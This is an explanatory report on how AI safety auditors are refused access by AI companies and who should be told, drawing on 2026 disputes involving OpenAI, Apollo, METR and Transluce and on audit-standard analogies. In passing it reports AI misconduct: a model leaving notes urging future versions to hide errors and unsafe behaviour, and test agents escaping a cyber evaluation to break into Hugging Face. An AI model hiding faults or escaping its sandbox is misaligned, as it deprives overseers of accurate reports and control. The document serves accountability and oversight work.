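# What happens when an AI safety auditor is refused access: escalation to boards, regulators and the public

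## How an auditor is refused access, and who can be told

An AI safety auditor is an outside person or body that checks an AI company's systems, practices or safety claims. The company holds nearly all the evidence for such a check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how the profession should work, lists what an auditor may need: model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditor has to request access to these, and the company can refuse. By the end of 2026, AI companies, auditors and governments had not settled who must be told about a refusal.

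An auditor might, for example, ask for the transcripts of a training run. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a model many tasks and rewards the attempts that score well. Each attempt can leave a transcript of the task, the model's written reasoning, its actions and its reward. Auditors want these records because a finished model may not show what went wrong during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has published findings that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, describes another use for the records in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being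 shut down, he explains, only the training data and logs can show whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

In November 2026, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI promised to supply results from reinforcement learning runs, with rewards and any available reasoning traces, UA.News reported. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo was accusing OpenAI of narrowing the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI now took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization,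 according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

An outsider can't tell from that exchange who is reading the agreement correctly. But if Meinke is right, the transcripts from every other part of training are now off limits, and OpenAI could impose that restriction without refusing any particular file. EconoTimes reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

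### The forms a refusal takes

A refusal can sensibly be defined as any answer that leaves the auditor without what they asked for. A plain no is the easiest kind to recognize. A company can deny outsiders any use of a model before release, which is the lowest level on the access scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It can also withhold one class of record. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's new assessors could see employees' conversations on the company's internal Slack.

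More often, the auditor is allowed a narrower assessment than it proposed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior at AI companies. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one large training run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

A company can restrict an audit by limiting its time as well as its scope. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced its assessment to fit, then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. These figures come from SecureBio's disclosure, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an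 AI model is safe* describes. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute also had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the launch date doesn't change, delaying access amounts to refusing it, because a record that arrives after the launch can't inform the decision to launch.

Companies can also choose whom the auditor meets. OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may speak with, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak with more people. Boise State Public Radio reported that Von Arx worries about blind spots, because employees tell auditors what the auditors have missed. The people on an approved list may be honest and still not know about the problem.

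Sometimes an auditor is offered a substitute for the access they requested, such as a chat window instead of the inside of a model, or a summary instead of raw logs. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators often have only "black-box" access, meaning that they can question a model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings, and they can't verify much of the written information they receive. A substitute can be acceptable as long as the auditor can still check the claim they came to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to hand over.

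A company refuses access most completely by leaving the audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information. Each company could "exit silently" at any point before it approved the release of that information. If one had done so, the public might never have known that it had taken part. The companies could also redact what METR published. Unlike a refusal, a redaction withholds information only from readers, because the auditor has already seen it.

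### The reasons companies give

OpenAI reserved the right to withhold material from Apollo on three grounds: technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats the list as a sign that OpenAI controls the assessment. It may be one, but each ground also has some merit.

The security worry is that what an auditor learns could help an attacker if it leaked. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its safety classifiers (the filters that catch dangerous requests) learns how to get around them. Trade secrets can also leak in less obvious ways. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model's log-probabilities, which express how likely each possible next word is, can reveal its size and architecture. They add that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally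 carry know-how from one to another.

"Technical infeasibility" is vaguer. It partly concerns tools, since software that would let an outsider study a model without being able to copy it probably has to become more efficient before companies can rely on it at scale. It also concerns the volume of material. Mother Jones reported that the outside researchers who looked into one OpenAI security incident in the summer of 2026 had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. Supervising visitors also takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate constraint.

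There are also two legal reasons to refuse access. The first is legal privilege, which protects confidential exchanges between a company and its lawyers. A company that shows them to an outsider risks losing that protection, which matters more during a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that California sued OpenAI over its safety record in November 2026. The second reason is privacy, because logs of a model in use can contain the conversations of customers or employees, who never agreed to an audit.

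The auditor cannot check any of these reasons without seeing the record that the company says is too sensitive to show. Unless a third party is allowed to see it, the auditor has to take the company's word.

### Where an auditor's access comes from

An auditor's options after a refusal depend on who granted the access, because usually only that party can enforce it.

Most AI safety auditors work under a contract with the company. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The company that grants access is also the one that can refuse it. An auditor who is refused can complain to a manager, use whatever rights the contract provides, or withdraw. Withdrawing is hard for a small nonprofit whose work depends on access to unreleased models.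 METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of its pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Government institutes have more standing but, in this role, hardly more power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models under what OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls "voluntary agreements". An institute that is refused access can report it to ministers or officials, which the company may not want, but the agreement gives the institute no power to order the company to comply. The US government also rolled out a voluntary framework by August 1, 2026 for reviewing certain powerful models before release. Semafor reported that only a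 few people have seen its text, so outsiders don't know what, if anything, happens after a refusal.

When a statute gives an auditor access, a company that refuses it breaks the law, and a regulator with compulsory powers can demand the material and punish the refusal. Inspectors of drug factories have this kind of access. It was rare in AI in 2026. NPR reported around the end of September that no law required third-party evaluations, and that the European Union's AI Act recommended them to large developers but did not require them.

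Finally, a company can employ its own auditors, though they aren't safety auditors in the sense used here because they aren't outsiders. Their access comes from an instruction by the chief executive or the board. If a department head refuses to hand over a file, whoever gave the instruction can order the department head to produce it, perhaps the same afternoon. But the company pays these auditors and can dismiss them, and people outside the company may never learn that there was a dispute.

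Embedded evaluators, outside auditors whose staff work inside the company for a period, are easy to misclassify in this scheme. They may sit beside employees and see much of what employees see, but their right to that access depends entirely on their contract.

### How the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, companies had fewer requests for access to refuse. They brought in outside reviewers shortly before a launch, according to TecnoAndroid, and the reviewers came by invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "inviting external experts" to test its models. Reviewers who expected only to test a finished model had little reason to ask for training logs or incident records.

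That changed after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site. They initially had two days, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same that day and promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Within days Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms. Evaluators published an open letter on September 18. On September 29 Apollo Research argued on its blog that outside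 testing means little without "employee-equivalent access".

Also on September 29, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices, NPR reported. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still undecided in October how much such an auditor may see, who pays for the work and to whom the auditor reports.

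According to the same CNBC report, OpenAI fired three employees for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that staff were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, and thezvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Apollo made its complaint less than three weeks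 later.

### Who must be told

Apollo's complaint reached the public through social media. An auditor in that position could go to other people. An escalation route is an agreed or legally required sequence of such people, each with a deadline to answer. There are four main views on who it must include.

Views differ on who should be told when a company refuses an auditor access. One view is that no one outside management needs to be told, because the auditor can settle the matter with the executives who signed the agreement. A second is that the refusal should go to the board of directors, or to a board committee that oversees safety or audit. A third is that the auditor should publish what the company withheld and which conclusions the auditor cannot draw as a result. A fourth is that a regulator must be told, whether or not the company or the auditor wants this.

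## The view that the company and the auditor should settle refusals between themselves

On this view, a refusal is a disagreement between the two parties to a contract, who should resolve it themselves. The auditor complains to the manager who runs the assessment, then perhaps to the executives who signed the agreement. If the executives also say no, the auditor can accept the answer or leave. The executives may tell the board or a regulator but are not obliged to. Much outside testing of AI models has worked in roughly this way, and companies have better reasons for keeping it than avoiding embarrassment.

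### The companies' case for discretion

Auditors work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. thezvi, who criticizes OpenAI's November agreements at length, still tells readers to be happy about them because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". A company that can stop inviting auditors may offer them less if each offer becomes more burdensome. If every declined request went automatically to a regulator, a cautious company lawyer might recommend inviting fewer auditors, or defining each assessment so tightly that the auditor had little left to ask for. Companies would have a reason to take that advice, though it's hard to know how many would.

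Companies have also used their discretion to grant a fair amount of access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests on early versions of its models before launch. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of risks including deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot gave more. They provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, but it can do so only if companies agree to take part again.

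How much a company can safely show depends partly on who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, reports that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and that they adjust access to suit the model, its expected use and the assessor's qualifications. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the extreme case, because anyone who copies them has the model. A company with discretion can give a government institute with a secure building more access than it gives a three-person nonprofit. A fixed right of access would treat the two alike or need a long list of exceptions.

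The Frontier Model Forum also holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes and corporate governance but don't replace them. It points out that internal teams have deep knowledge of their own systems. If so, a refusal may be less alarming than it sounds, because competent people inside the company have probably examined the record that the auditor couldn't see. But the auditor is often there to check those same people's claims.

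The two sides can prevent many disputes by agreeing on what the auditor will see before the work begins. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which OpenAI announced its four assessors, says in a passage quoted by thezvi that each engagement starts with an agreed scope and with the access, resources and safety arrangements that a rigorous assessment needs. Agreeing on access early gives the company's security staff time to prepare. It also gives the auditor some leverage, because a company that wants to announce a respected assessor doesn't yet have its signature. But investigations change direction. An auditor who finds something odd in one training run will want to look at the run before it, and may have had no reason to put that run on the original list.

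Speed matters too, because the assessments are short. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four assessors, has six weeks inside OpenAI. A manager might answer a request the same day, while a board committee that took two weeks to reply would use up a third of the assessment.

OpenAI and METR settled one small dispute of this kind in 2025. METR had reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and its write-up mentioned differences between a paper OpenAI had published and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so and disclosed the edit in a note, adding that its conclusions had not changed (METR, 2025). OpenAI published its own account of which recommendations it had applied and why. A board or a regulator would probably have added little.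 However, METR had already seen the draft, and the dispute was only over whether METR could mention it. A refusal that prevents an auditor from answering its main question is a harder case.

### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors have different terms, but the company also drew up shared protocols. The protocols it lists cover dispute resolution, scoping, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication.

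Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test) are good enough. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the work. From early December, Transluce's staff have access to "a handful" of OpenAI models, at least one of them internal-only, and to those models' raw chains of thought. They can review selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also use some of their own tools. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

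Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce names no limits on OpenAI's grounds for refusing, but it will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. If the two disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its point of contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the Committee directly.

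"Other conditions" in this clause could include a late delivery or an interview that never takes place, so Transluce can complain about most of the ways in which a company might refuse it. Because Transluce can complain directly to the Committee, an executive can't stop a complaint by ignoring it. But Transluce mentions no deadline at any step, no duty on the Committee to reply, and no rule that OpenAI must hand over the material if the Committee sides with Transluce. The contract itself may contain more than Transluce's summary.

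Apollo's terms restrict the reasons OpenAI can give. Apollo's six staff have four months to assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's post:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI provides material relevant to these claims for agreed models and periods. It can still withhold this material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. But it agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavorable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

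Apollo would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken that promise. Records that look bad for a company often contain something it can legitimately protect. Suppose training logs show a model hiding its mistakes but also reveal how OpenAI designs its rewards. OpenAI could withhold them as intellectual property, and Apollo, unable to read them, couldn't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or avoiding bad news. The wording also allows mixed motives, since a company with two reasons for withholding a record isn't withholding it simply because the record is unfavorable.

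The limits on the assessment may matter more than the grounds for withholding, because OpenAI doesn't need a reason to withhold a record about a model or period that the agreement doesn't cover.

METR has considerable freedom within a narrow scope. It will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets the priorities and designs the experiments, and it can sample the run's checkpoints (saved versions of the model), transcripts and monitoring records, according to the part of OpenAI's post that thezvi quotes. METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

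When OpenAI announced the program, it had only a preliminary agreement with METR on a second assessment, and they had not yet settled its scope. That assessment would examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. During such negotiations, a company can hold out for a smaller assessment without formally declining a request. A route for complaints about an assessment in progress may not help the auditor at that stage.

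Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to a contractor than an auditor. It will monitor training runs and help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Infobae reported that OpenAI is paying Goodfire and Apollo, while METR and Transluce are taking no fee but might accept computing credits. Goodfire has announced that it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, but Mother Jones criticized the phrase as undefined. Settling refusals privately suits this arrangement well, because if OpenAI withholds data from a firm it pays to help fix its models, much of the harm falls on OpenAI. When an assessor is writing for the public, more of the harm from a refusal falls on people outside the company.

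According to Infobae, OpenAI also told reporters that its Safety and Security Committee will have access to full reports and can speak directly with assessors. The table compares what the assessors, OpenAI and the press have made public about each agreement.

| | Transluce | Apollo | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | OpenAI decides on any request beyond the agreed list | OpenAI, within agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI and METR agree the scope; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI grants "deep access" |
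| Grounds for withholding | None specified | Infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because data are unfavorable | None reported | None reported |
| Who hears a complaint | Point of contact, then executives and the Committee; Transluce can also approach the Committee directly | The Committee can speak with assessors | The Committee can speak with assessors | The Committee can speak with assessors |
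| Deadline for an answer | None in Transluce's summary | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Duty to grant access | None in Transluce's summary for further requests | OpenAI may not withhold data merely because they are unfavorable | OpenAI will provide samples of listed records from one run | No details reported |

An assessor listed as "None reported" may still have protection. OpenAI lists dispute resolution among its shared protocols, so the other three assessors may well have a route like Transluce's.

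Anthropic began with a larger promise of independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, as thezvi describes it. If Anthropic keeps that promise literally, its evaluators will have fewer requests to negotiate, because they can open many files without asking unless the company intervenes. But employees of a large AI company presumably can't open everything, so an auditor with the same permissions would sometimes need to ask for more. A promise of broad access doesn't determine who would hear a complaint if the company refused.

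### Whether anyone has to act on a complaint

Suppose that in its second week Transluce asks for transcripts from a model that isn't on its list. Its point of contact at OpenAI declines. Transluce appeals to the executives, who are also responsible for getting models released, and they take ten days to say no. Transluce writes to the Committee in the fourth week, and the Committee replies in the seventh that OpenAI should have provided the transcripts. Transluce's staff have already left the building, so the decision helps them only if OpenAI extends the pilot. OpenAI would have broken none of the terms in Transluce's summary.

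Transluce can therefore get its complaint to the Committee, but it can't count on getting a timely answer or the transcripts. Even if the Committee has the power to overrule the executives, Transluce's published terms don't oblige the Committee to do so.

A defender of private settlement could answer that OpenAI has a reason to treat complaints fairly if it wants credible assessors to return. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and more of OpenAI's evaluations, thezvi reports. But an auditor that hopes for broader access also has a reason to avoid disputes now. METR has acknowledged feeling this kind of pressure in its own pilot. The auditor probably feels it more strongly than the company does, because OpenAI can choose among several assessors, while few companies have models like OpenAI's.

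The first step of the route has its own weakness, because the point of contact is an employee who must judge how much the company wants to share. Boise State Public Radio reported that Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI fired, had been the technical point of contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, the next point of contact has grounds to be cautious, because sharing something without authorization could get them fired, while refusing a reasonable request carries little personal risk.

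The companies' arguments mostly concern what an auditor should see. Security and speed are good reasons to let OpenAI make the first decision about access, but they are much weaker reasons to keep a refusal private. A notice to a board committee might state that Transluce asked for one model's training transcripts on December 8 and that OpenAI declined on security grounds. Such a notice needn't contain weights or trade secrets, and it would take a few minutes to write.

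The argument that auditors come by invitation is harder to answer, because a company might invite fewer of them if it expected others to hear about its refusals. The Transluce agreement is some evidence against this, since OpenAI invited Transluce in while accepting that Transluce could go to the Committee and publish the requests OpenAI declined. But OpenAI was under unusual political pressure at the time, and another company might not have accepted the same terms.

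### How far the terms fall short of employee-like access

Critics object that OpenAI set the starting point too low. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. It compared these terms with what METR had described in October as ideal for independent experiments: access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

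thezvi has a different objection, which is about the subject of the assessments. None of the four tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator. An auditor who wanted to check this would have to negotiate a new assessment.

These limits make private settlement harder to defend. If an auditor starts with access to nearly everything, the company has to refuse only a few unusual requests, which the two sides may well be able to settle informally. But an auditor that starts with a handful of models and a list of approved people needs the company's permission for almost every new line of inquiry. Mikita Balesni, another of the fired researchers, wrote in a statement quoted by thezvi that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access and scope during his last week at OpenAI. He said he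 asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these mattered most for checking key safety claims, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI also describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded assessments to follow, according to ITPro. Apollo had wanted employee-equivalent access, including to records a developer might prefer to hide. It didn't get all of that, TecnoAndroid reported, but it still called the pilot an ambitious first step.

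Starting small is reasonable when the parties have little experience of embedded assessments. The second Transluce assessment would also cover how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model, which partly answers thezvi's objection. But Transluce says this assessment is only an intention and the two sides have not finalized the details. If OpenAI later offers a smaller one, Transluce can decline to take part, but its published terms would not oblige OpenAI to offer more.

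## The view that refusals must reach the board

OpenAI's executives take part in the release decisions that Transluce hopes to examine in its second assessment. An executive who refuses to show Transluce the records may be protecting a trade secret or shielding their own judgment from review. If Transluce complains, the complaint may go to the same executive. People who want refusals to reach the board point to this conflict of interest. Directors can overrule or replace executives, so a company could correct a bad refusal without an outside authority stepping in.

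Directors can do this only if someone tells them, and most of what a board knows comes from the managers it supervises. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that sees OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public, has reconstructed the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages but didn't understand the significance. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

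The coalition doesn't know whether anyone told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures. If nobody did, the committee had the power to halt a release but no reason to consider using it. An outside auditor could have given the directors information that hadn't passed through management.

### What evaluators asked for in September 2026

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026, calls on AI companies to allow embedded evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and "other privileged oversight bodies". Executives could then not delay or rewrite evaluators' messages. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people who work at METR and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity.

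The letter's signatories ask that evaluators be allowed to speak to the board, not that they be required to report refusals. An evaluator worried about losing the next assessment could stay silent, and so could the company. The letter also doesn't require directors to reply or set a deadline for replies.

If a company met all the signatories' other conditions, it would refuse fewer requests, and an evaluator would risk less by telling the board about those it did refuse. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funded even after unflattering findings. They describe their list as incomplete and want such conditions standardized and enforced.

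### How internal auditors report a restriction

Other kinds of auditor have dealt with uncooperative managers for much longer, and their professional rules go further than the letter. Internal auditors check an organization's controls on behalf of its board. They may be employees or hired from outside, and a chief audit executive leads their work. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing* (2016), the chief audit executive had to tell the board about any interference with the scope of an audit, the work or the reporting of results, and discuss the implications.

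The Institute of Internal Auditors (2026) describes the current procedure in a guide to planning audits. It starts when auditors meet a "scope limitation", which can be a constraint on access to information, data, locations or personnel that prevents the planned work. Too little time or too few staff can also count, as can a request to shorten the audit or leave something out. The auditors pause the affected work, assess how much the restriction matters, and then discuss it with the appropriate managers. They should document the response. If the managers can't or won't resolve the problem and it remains material, the chief audit executive must formally document it and the attempts to fix it, and report it to the board or its audit committee.

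This procedure gives managers a fair chance to correct a mistake before directors hear about it. But it has no deadline, so a manager who keeps promising an answer could delay the report. The chief audit executive has to decide when reasonable efforts have failed.

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), directors should also ask both senior management and the chief audit executive whether any restriction on scope, access, authority or resources is limiting the auditors' work. They should meet the chief audit executive without senior management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. A director who asks directly can learn about a refusal that the auditor was reluctant to put in writing. Annual meetings would be too infrequent for a six-week AI assessment, but a director could ask the same question in a call halfway through.

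A separate rule covers risks that managers know about and accept. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Standard 2600*, which took effect in 2017, a chief audit executive who thought management had accepted too much risk had to raise it with senior management and, if that failed, with the board. The chief audit executive was not responsible for resolving the risk. The current version is Standard 11.5. Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) interprets it to mean that the chief audit executive and the board should agree on how to document and communicate risks that exceed the organization's risk appetite.

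An AI company might trigger both rules at once. If executives withhold training transcripts and release the model anyway, they restrict the audit and accept whatever risk the transcripts might have revealed. The board would need to know that a launch depended on the transcripts as well as that they were missing, because otherwise it might treat the matter as an administrative problem.

### How financial auditors report one

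The auditors who check a company's published accounts are outsiders, so they are closer to AI safety auditors. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under its *AS 1301* (2012), they should tell the audit committee about any significant difficulty. Examples include significant delays by management, unavailable staff, unwillingness to provide needed information, unreasonable restrictions, and an unreasonably short time to finish the work. The four days SecureBio had with the Astra model might well have counted as unreasonably short.

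The auditor must tell the committee in good time and before issuing a report. The auditor can do this orally or in writing but must document the communication. If the matter is urgent, the auditor can tell the committee's chair first.

An internal auditor reports only the restrictions that managers have failed to resolve, while the PCAOB's rule also covers problems that management later fixes. If an AI company withheld a set of logs for three weeks of a six-week assessment and then handed them over, an auditor following the internal procedure might consider the matter closed. Under the PCAOB's rule, the auditor would still report the delay if it was significant. This makes it harder for a company to use up an auditor's time and then avoid consequences by complying at the end.

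A financial auditor also has to agree the terms of the work with the audit committee at the start, record them in an engagement letter, and decline the job if they can't reach an understanding. The directors therefore know what the auditor expected to see. An AI company's directors may learn the terms of a safety assessment only when they receive a complaint about it, and would then have to work out whether the auditor was entitled to the record it was refused.

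The equivalent rule in the International Standards on Auditing, which many other countries use, is *ISA 260 (Revised), Communication with Those Charged with Governance*. Under it, auditors must report to the board even if management has already done so. This protects directors from a misleading summary, such as an executive saying that an assessor had "adjusted its scope" when the executive had refused the assessor's main request. An earlier British and Irish version from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), *ISA (UK and Ireland) 260 Communication with those charged with governance*, lists much the same difficulties as the PCAOB does. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 260 (Revised November 2019)* (2019) doesn't prevent auditors from raising matters beyond the required subjects with the board.

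| | Trigger | Recipient | Record | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Internal Auditors | A material restriction that management has not resolved | The board or its audit committee | The restriction and the attempts to resolve it | Promptly, after trying management |
| PCAOB | Any significant difficulty, including delay or refusal by management | The audit committee, or its chair first | The communication itself, in the auditor's working papers | Before the auditor issues a report |
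| *ISA 260 (Revised)* | Significant difficulties during the audit | Those charged with governance | For oral reports, what the auditor said, when and to whom | In good time |

Auditors don't always follow these rules. Mondaq's *Recent PCAOB Sweeps Pressure Audit Committees* reports that nine audit firms outside the four largest agreed to settle charges over their communications with audit committees. Some had only failed to document a committee's approval, but others had failed to tell a committee about significant audit risks. *Audit Committees* (2023), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that many committee chairs interviewed by the PCAOB mentioned "inconsistent or last-minute communication with auditors". The PCAOB can at least punish a firm that fails to communicate. An AI safety auditor working under a private contract has no comparable regulator, so a similar rule would depend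 on the auditor's willingness to follow it.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, whose directors have a duty of oversight. That duty may give them a legal reason to act on a refusal once they know about it.

The duty takes its usual name from the Caremark case of 1996, which concerned illegal payments by a health care company. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, stockholders who sue must show bad faith, and most such suits fail.

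Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) was an exception, at least at its first stage. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder obtained company records and used them to argue that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no process that required managers to pass on bad results. Managers had received warnings of contamination that never appeared in the board's minutes. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed without finding the directors liable. It treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream.

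None of these cases involved a company refusing an auditor, so applying them to AI is an inference. Model safety is arguably as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Directors who are notified that executives have withheld the records behind a safety claim know that nobody independent has been able to check it. If they ignored several such notices and a disaster followed, a stockholder could present the notices as warning signs that the directors had consciously disregarded. A single refusal with a credible security reason would be much weaker evidence.

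The inference has a weak point, because successful oversight claims usually involve violations of law. Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors responsible for failing to supervise ordinary business risks, and a company breaks no law by refusing a voluntary auditor. A refusal would be more serious if it prevented an auditor from checking compliance with the law. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under a California law, SB 53, if it fails to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI refused to let an auditor check this, its directors would have been warned about a possible legal violation. None of OpenAI's November agreements covers compliance with the framework.

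Keeping refusals from directors to protect them legally is risky, because the claim in Marchand was based on the lack of a reporting system. Executives may also have their own duty to report. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must report warning signs in their areas to their superiors or the board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no stockholders. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the duties of the Foundation's directors, so private lawsuits are less of a threat to the committee than to an ordinary board.

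### The boards that would hear about a refusal

OpenAI's committee has considerable formal power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain has compared with the company's conduct. Under these concessions, the committee oversees safety and security practices at the operating company, a public benefit corporation, and can require it to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

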